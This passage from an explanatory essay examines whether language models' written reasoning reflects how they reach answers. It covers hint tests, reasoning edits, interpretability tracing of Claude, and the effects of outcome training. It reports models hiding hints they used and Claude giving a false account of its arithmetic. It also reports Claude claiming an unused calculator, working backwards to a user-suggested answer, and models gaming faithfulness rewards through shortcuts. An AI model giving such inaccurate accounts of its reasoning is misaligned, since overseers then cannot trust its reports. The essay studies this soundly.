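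There is good evidence that these thoughts affected the actions. When Hu and Clune replaced the program's thoughts with correct ones, it completed nearly every task, including the hardest. Reading the thoughts also helped them find a fault. An early version kept switching between wrong plans because it had received only correct thoughts in training and had not learned to recover from a bad one. This is the same kind of distribution shift that made the kart fall off its track. Hu and Clune fixed the fault by gradually making the program rely on its own thoughts during training.

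However, the thoughts came from a hand-written program, not from humans. The program solves BabyAI tasks by following rules, and Hu and Clune translated its internal states into sentences such as "open red door to explore". They produced a million demonstrations this way. To make the data more realistic, they added random thoughts and actions, with a 1% chance at each step.

Apart from this noise, every thought in the data stated the plan that produced the next action. People's commentary may not do this, and Hu and Clune warn that a program could pick up "false yet persuasive rationalizations" from it. The experiment therefore shows that a program can learn faithful reasoning from faithful examples, but not what it would learn from human commentary.

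### Testing whether a stated reason matters

One way to test faithfulness is to add something that influences the answer and check whether the reasoning mentions it. The stocking experiment worked like this, with position as the influence. For language models, researchers usually add a hint to a question. *CRoS* (2026) describes a careful version:

1. Ask the model open-ended questions, and keep those it answers correctly.
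2. Ask them again with a hint that suggests a particular wrong answer.
3. Count the cases in which the model switches to the suggested answer. It is unlikely to have reached the same wrong answer by guessing.
4. Have another language model check how often the reasoning in those cases admits that the hint had an influence.

The faithfulness score is the share of answers changed by a hint for which the reasoning describes the hint's effect. If a hint changes 200 answers out of 1,000 and the reasoning describes that effect in 50 of those 200 cases, the score is 25%. The score excludes the 800 unchanged answers.

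Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, ran tests of this kind in 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it had used it, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39%. In the rest, a reader would have seen an argument for the answer but no mention of the hint that had prompted it. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) reports that the result also depends on where the cue appears and how the model receives it.

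Another way to test faithfulness is to edit the reasoning and see whether the action changes. If a shopping model writes "I want the cheapest one", a researcher can change this to "I want the best-rated one" and let the model continue. If it still clicks on the cheapest product, the stated reason probably did not affect its choice. Researchers have also cut the reasoning short or inserted a mistake. According to *Of Chains and Gains* (2026), earlier studies found that the answer often stays the same when part of the reasoning is missing.

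Edits can also mislead, because a model may react to the change in format rather than content. *Why2Speak* (2026) studied models that decide whether to act or hold back, and found that most of the effect of editing came from the format. Suppose deleting the reasoning changes 30% of a model's actions, but replacing it with meaningless text of the same length changes 26%. Most of the apparent dependence then comes from the presence of text, whatever its content.

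*Of Chains and Gains* points out that even if an experiment shows that the reasoning contains enough information to support the answer, the model may not have needed the reasoning to reach it. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that models often keep writing reasoning long after they have settled on an answer.

A correct answer is not evidence that a model's written reasoning is faithful. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) measured how much a model's answer depends on reasoning steps whose meaning does not support it. Across several models and sets of questions, this dependence was not consistently related to whether the answer was correct. It did correlate with the model's uncertainty (0.33 to 0.80), so a model's explanation may deserve less trust when its uncertainty is high.

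### How Claude adds two numbers

A more direct test is to look inside the model. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how researchers followed the calculations in Claude 3.5 Haiku as it worked out 36 + 59 without writing any steps. They found two main routes that ran in parallel:

- One estimated the size of the answer and put it somewhere near 92.
- The other worked out the last digit. It used a memorised fact, that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5.

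The number ending in 5 closest to 92 is 95, the right answer. But when the researchers asked Claude how it got there, it described the method children learn at school. It wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and then added 3, 5 and 1 to get 9.

Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations that people had written, but had to find its own way of doing arithmetic internally. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes that human-style reasons will make a model understandable, because the model's explanation is clear, familiar and mathematically correct but does not describe what the model did.

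The same research includes a case of faithful reasoning. When Claude had to find the square root of 0.64, it wrote that it was computing the square root of 64, and the researchers could see it doing so. The cosine of 23,423 was too hard for it, and it claimed to have used a calculator that it did not have, but the researchers found no trace of a real calculation.

In another version of the cosine problem, the user suggested that the final answer might be 4. The final answer was 5 times the cosine, so Claude worked backwards from 4 and reported a cosine of 0.8. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the reasoning changed to match. Changing the suggestion in the square-root problem made no difference, and Claude still found that the square root of 64 is 8.

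These are a few hand-picked examples from one model. Anthropic says that its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even for short prompts, and that understanding the results for a prompt of tens of words takes a few hours of human work. Nobody can yet routinely check long reasoning this way.

### What training on outcomes does to the reasoning

Outcome training usually rewards only the final answer, so it does not directly favour reasoning that people can follow or that gives the model's real reason for its answer.

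The developers of DeepSeek-R1 reported that an earlier version, trained with outcome rewards alone, produced reasoning that mixed languages and was hard to read. *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (2026) describes another problem, in which a model repeatedly writes "Wait" or "Hold on" and abandons its current line of thought. Some backtracking is useful, but a lot of it makes the reasoning hard to follow and may mean that much of the text does not contribute to the answer.

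The evidence on faithfulness is mostly negative. In Chen and colleagues' tests, outcome training at first made a model more likely to mention hints, but the rate levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another. *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026) studied models that answer questions about images. Their reasoning generally became less faithful as training went on, even on ordinary questions with no misleading captions. *Of Chains and Gains* cites work in which models trained for reasoning were less likely to follow errors that researchers had inserted into the written steps. That makes a model more robust, but it also means the written steps have less influence on the answer.

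An obvious remedy is to reward faithfulness as well, but this has been difficult to do:

- In the image study, the model received credit only if its answer was correct and its reasoning supported it. Training settled on shortcuts instead of teaching the model to tell valid reasoning from invalid reasoning.
- *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance* found that rewards for correctness and for faithfulness each worked alone. When the researchers added them together, they largely cancelled out and the model learned little.
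- *Why2Speak* rewarded a model when its actions depended on its reasoning, and found no measurable improvement. The model could earn the reward by depending on the presence of some text, whatever the text contained. Repeating the same training with different random settings also made more difference than changing the reward.

The problem may still be solvable. *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance* introduces a training method, REMUL, that improved faithfulness, including on new kinds of problem. These studies use different tasks and definitions of faithfulness, so their results don't give a single estimate of how much harm outcome training does.

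### Tasks that need written steps

The main argument for treating written reasoning as an explanation is that a model sometimes needs it. Few people can multiply two four-digit numbers in their heads, but many can do it on paper, and the figures they write down are part of the calculation. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* cites work by Emmons and colleagues and by Sydney Von Arx that found a model's reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform well.

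This defence also explains why the hint tests give such low scores. A model doesn't need written steps to repeat a suggested answer, so it can use the hint without mentioning it. Similarly, in the addition example, Claude found the answer before it wrote any explanation. Neither result shows that the reasoning would be unfaithful on a problem too hard for the model to solve without written steps.

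But people can't always understand the text a model needs, just as a person's rough notes may be essential to their work and still confuse other people. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* also cites Levy and colleagues, who regard a chain of thought as a place to store the state of a computation rather than as a message to a reader.

Written reasoning can also be informative without being a faithful account of what the model does. *BIASTRACE* (Ramineni, Rahmani and colleagues, 2026) collected reasoning from models answering questions about people from different social groups. Many of the questions did not give enough information to decide, so the correct answer was "unknown". Another language model labelled features of the reasoning, such as assumptions about a group or repeated second-guessing. The study then tested whether these features predicted wrong answers that matched a stereotype.

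In this analysis, 0.72% of the two models' answers were biased in this sense. A predictor that used the labels, along with the type of question and prompt, scored 0.44 on a measure where guessing would score about 0.007. Repeated second-guessing was the strongest warning sign in the reasoning, stronger than openly stereotyped assumptions. An unclear question could cause both second-guessing and biased answers, so this result doesn't show that one causes the other. A reader can still use second-guessing as a warning without believing that the text describes how the model reached its answer.

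Predicting a click does not require a long calculation, so the main argument for trusting written reasoning gives little support to the shopping models' reasons. Qwen2.5-7B did almost as well when Lu and colleagues trained it without any reasons. If a model can choose an action without writing a reason, its choice may not depend on the reason when it does write one. Before relying on the reasons, a developer would have to edit them and check whether the model's clicks change.
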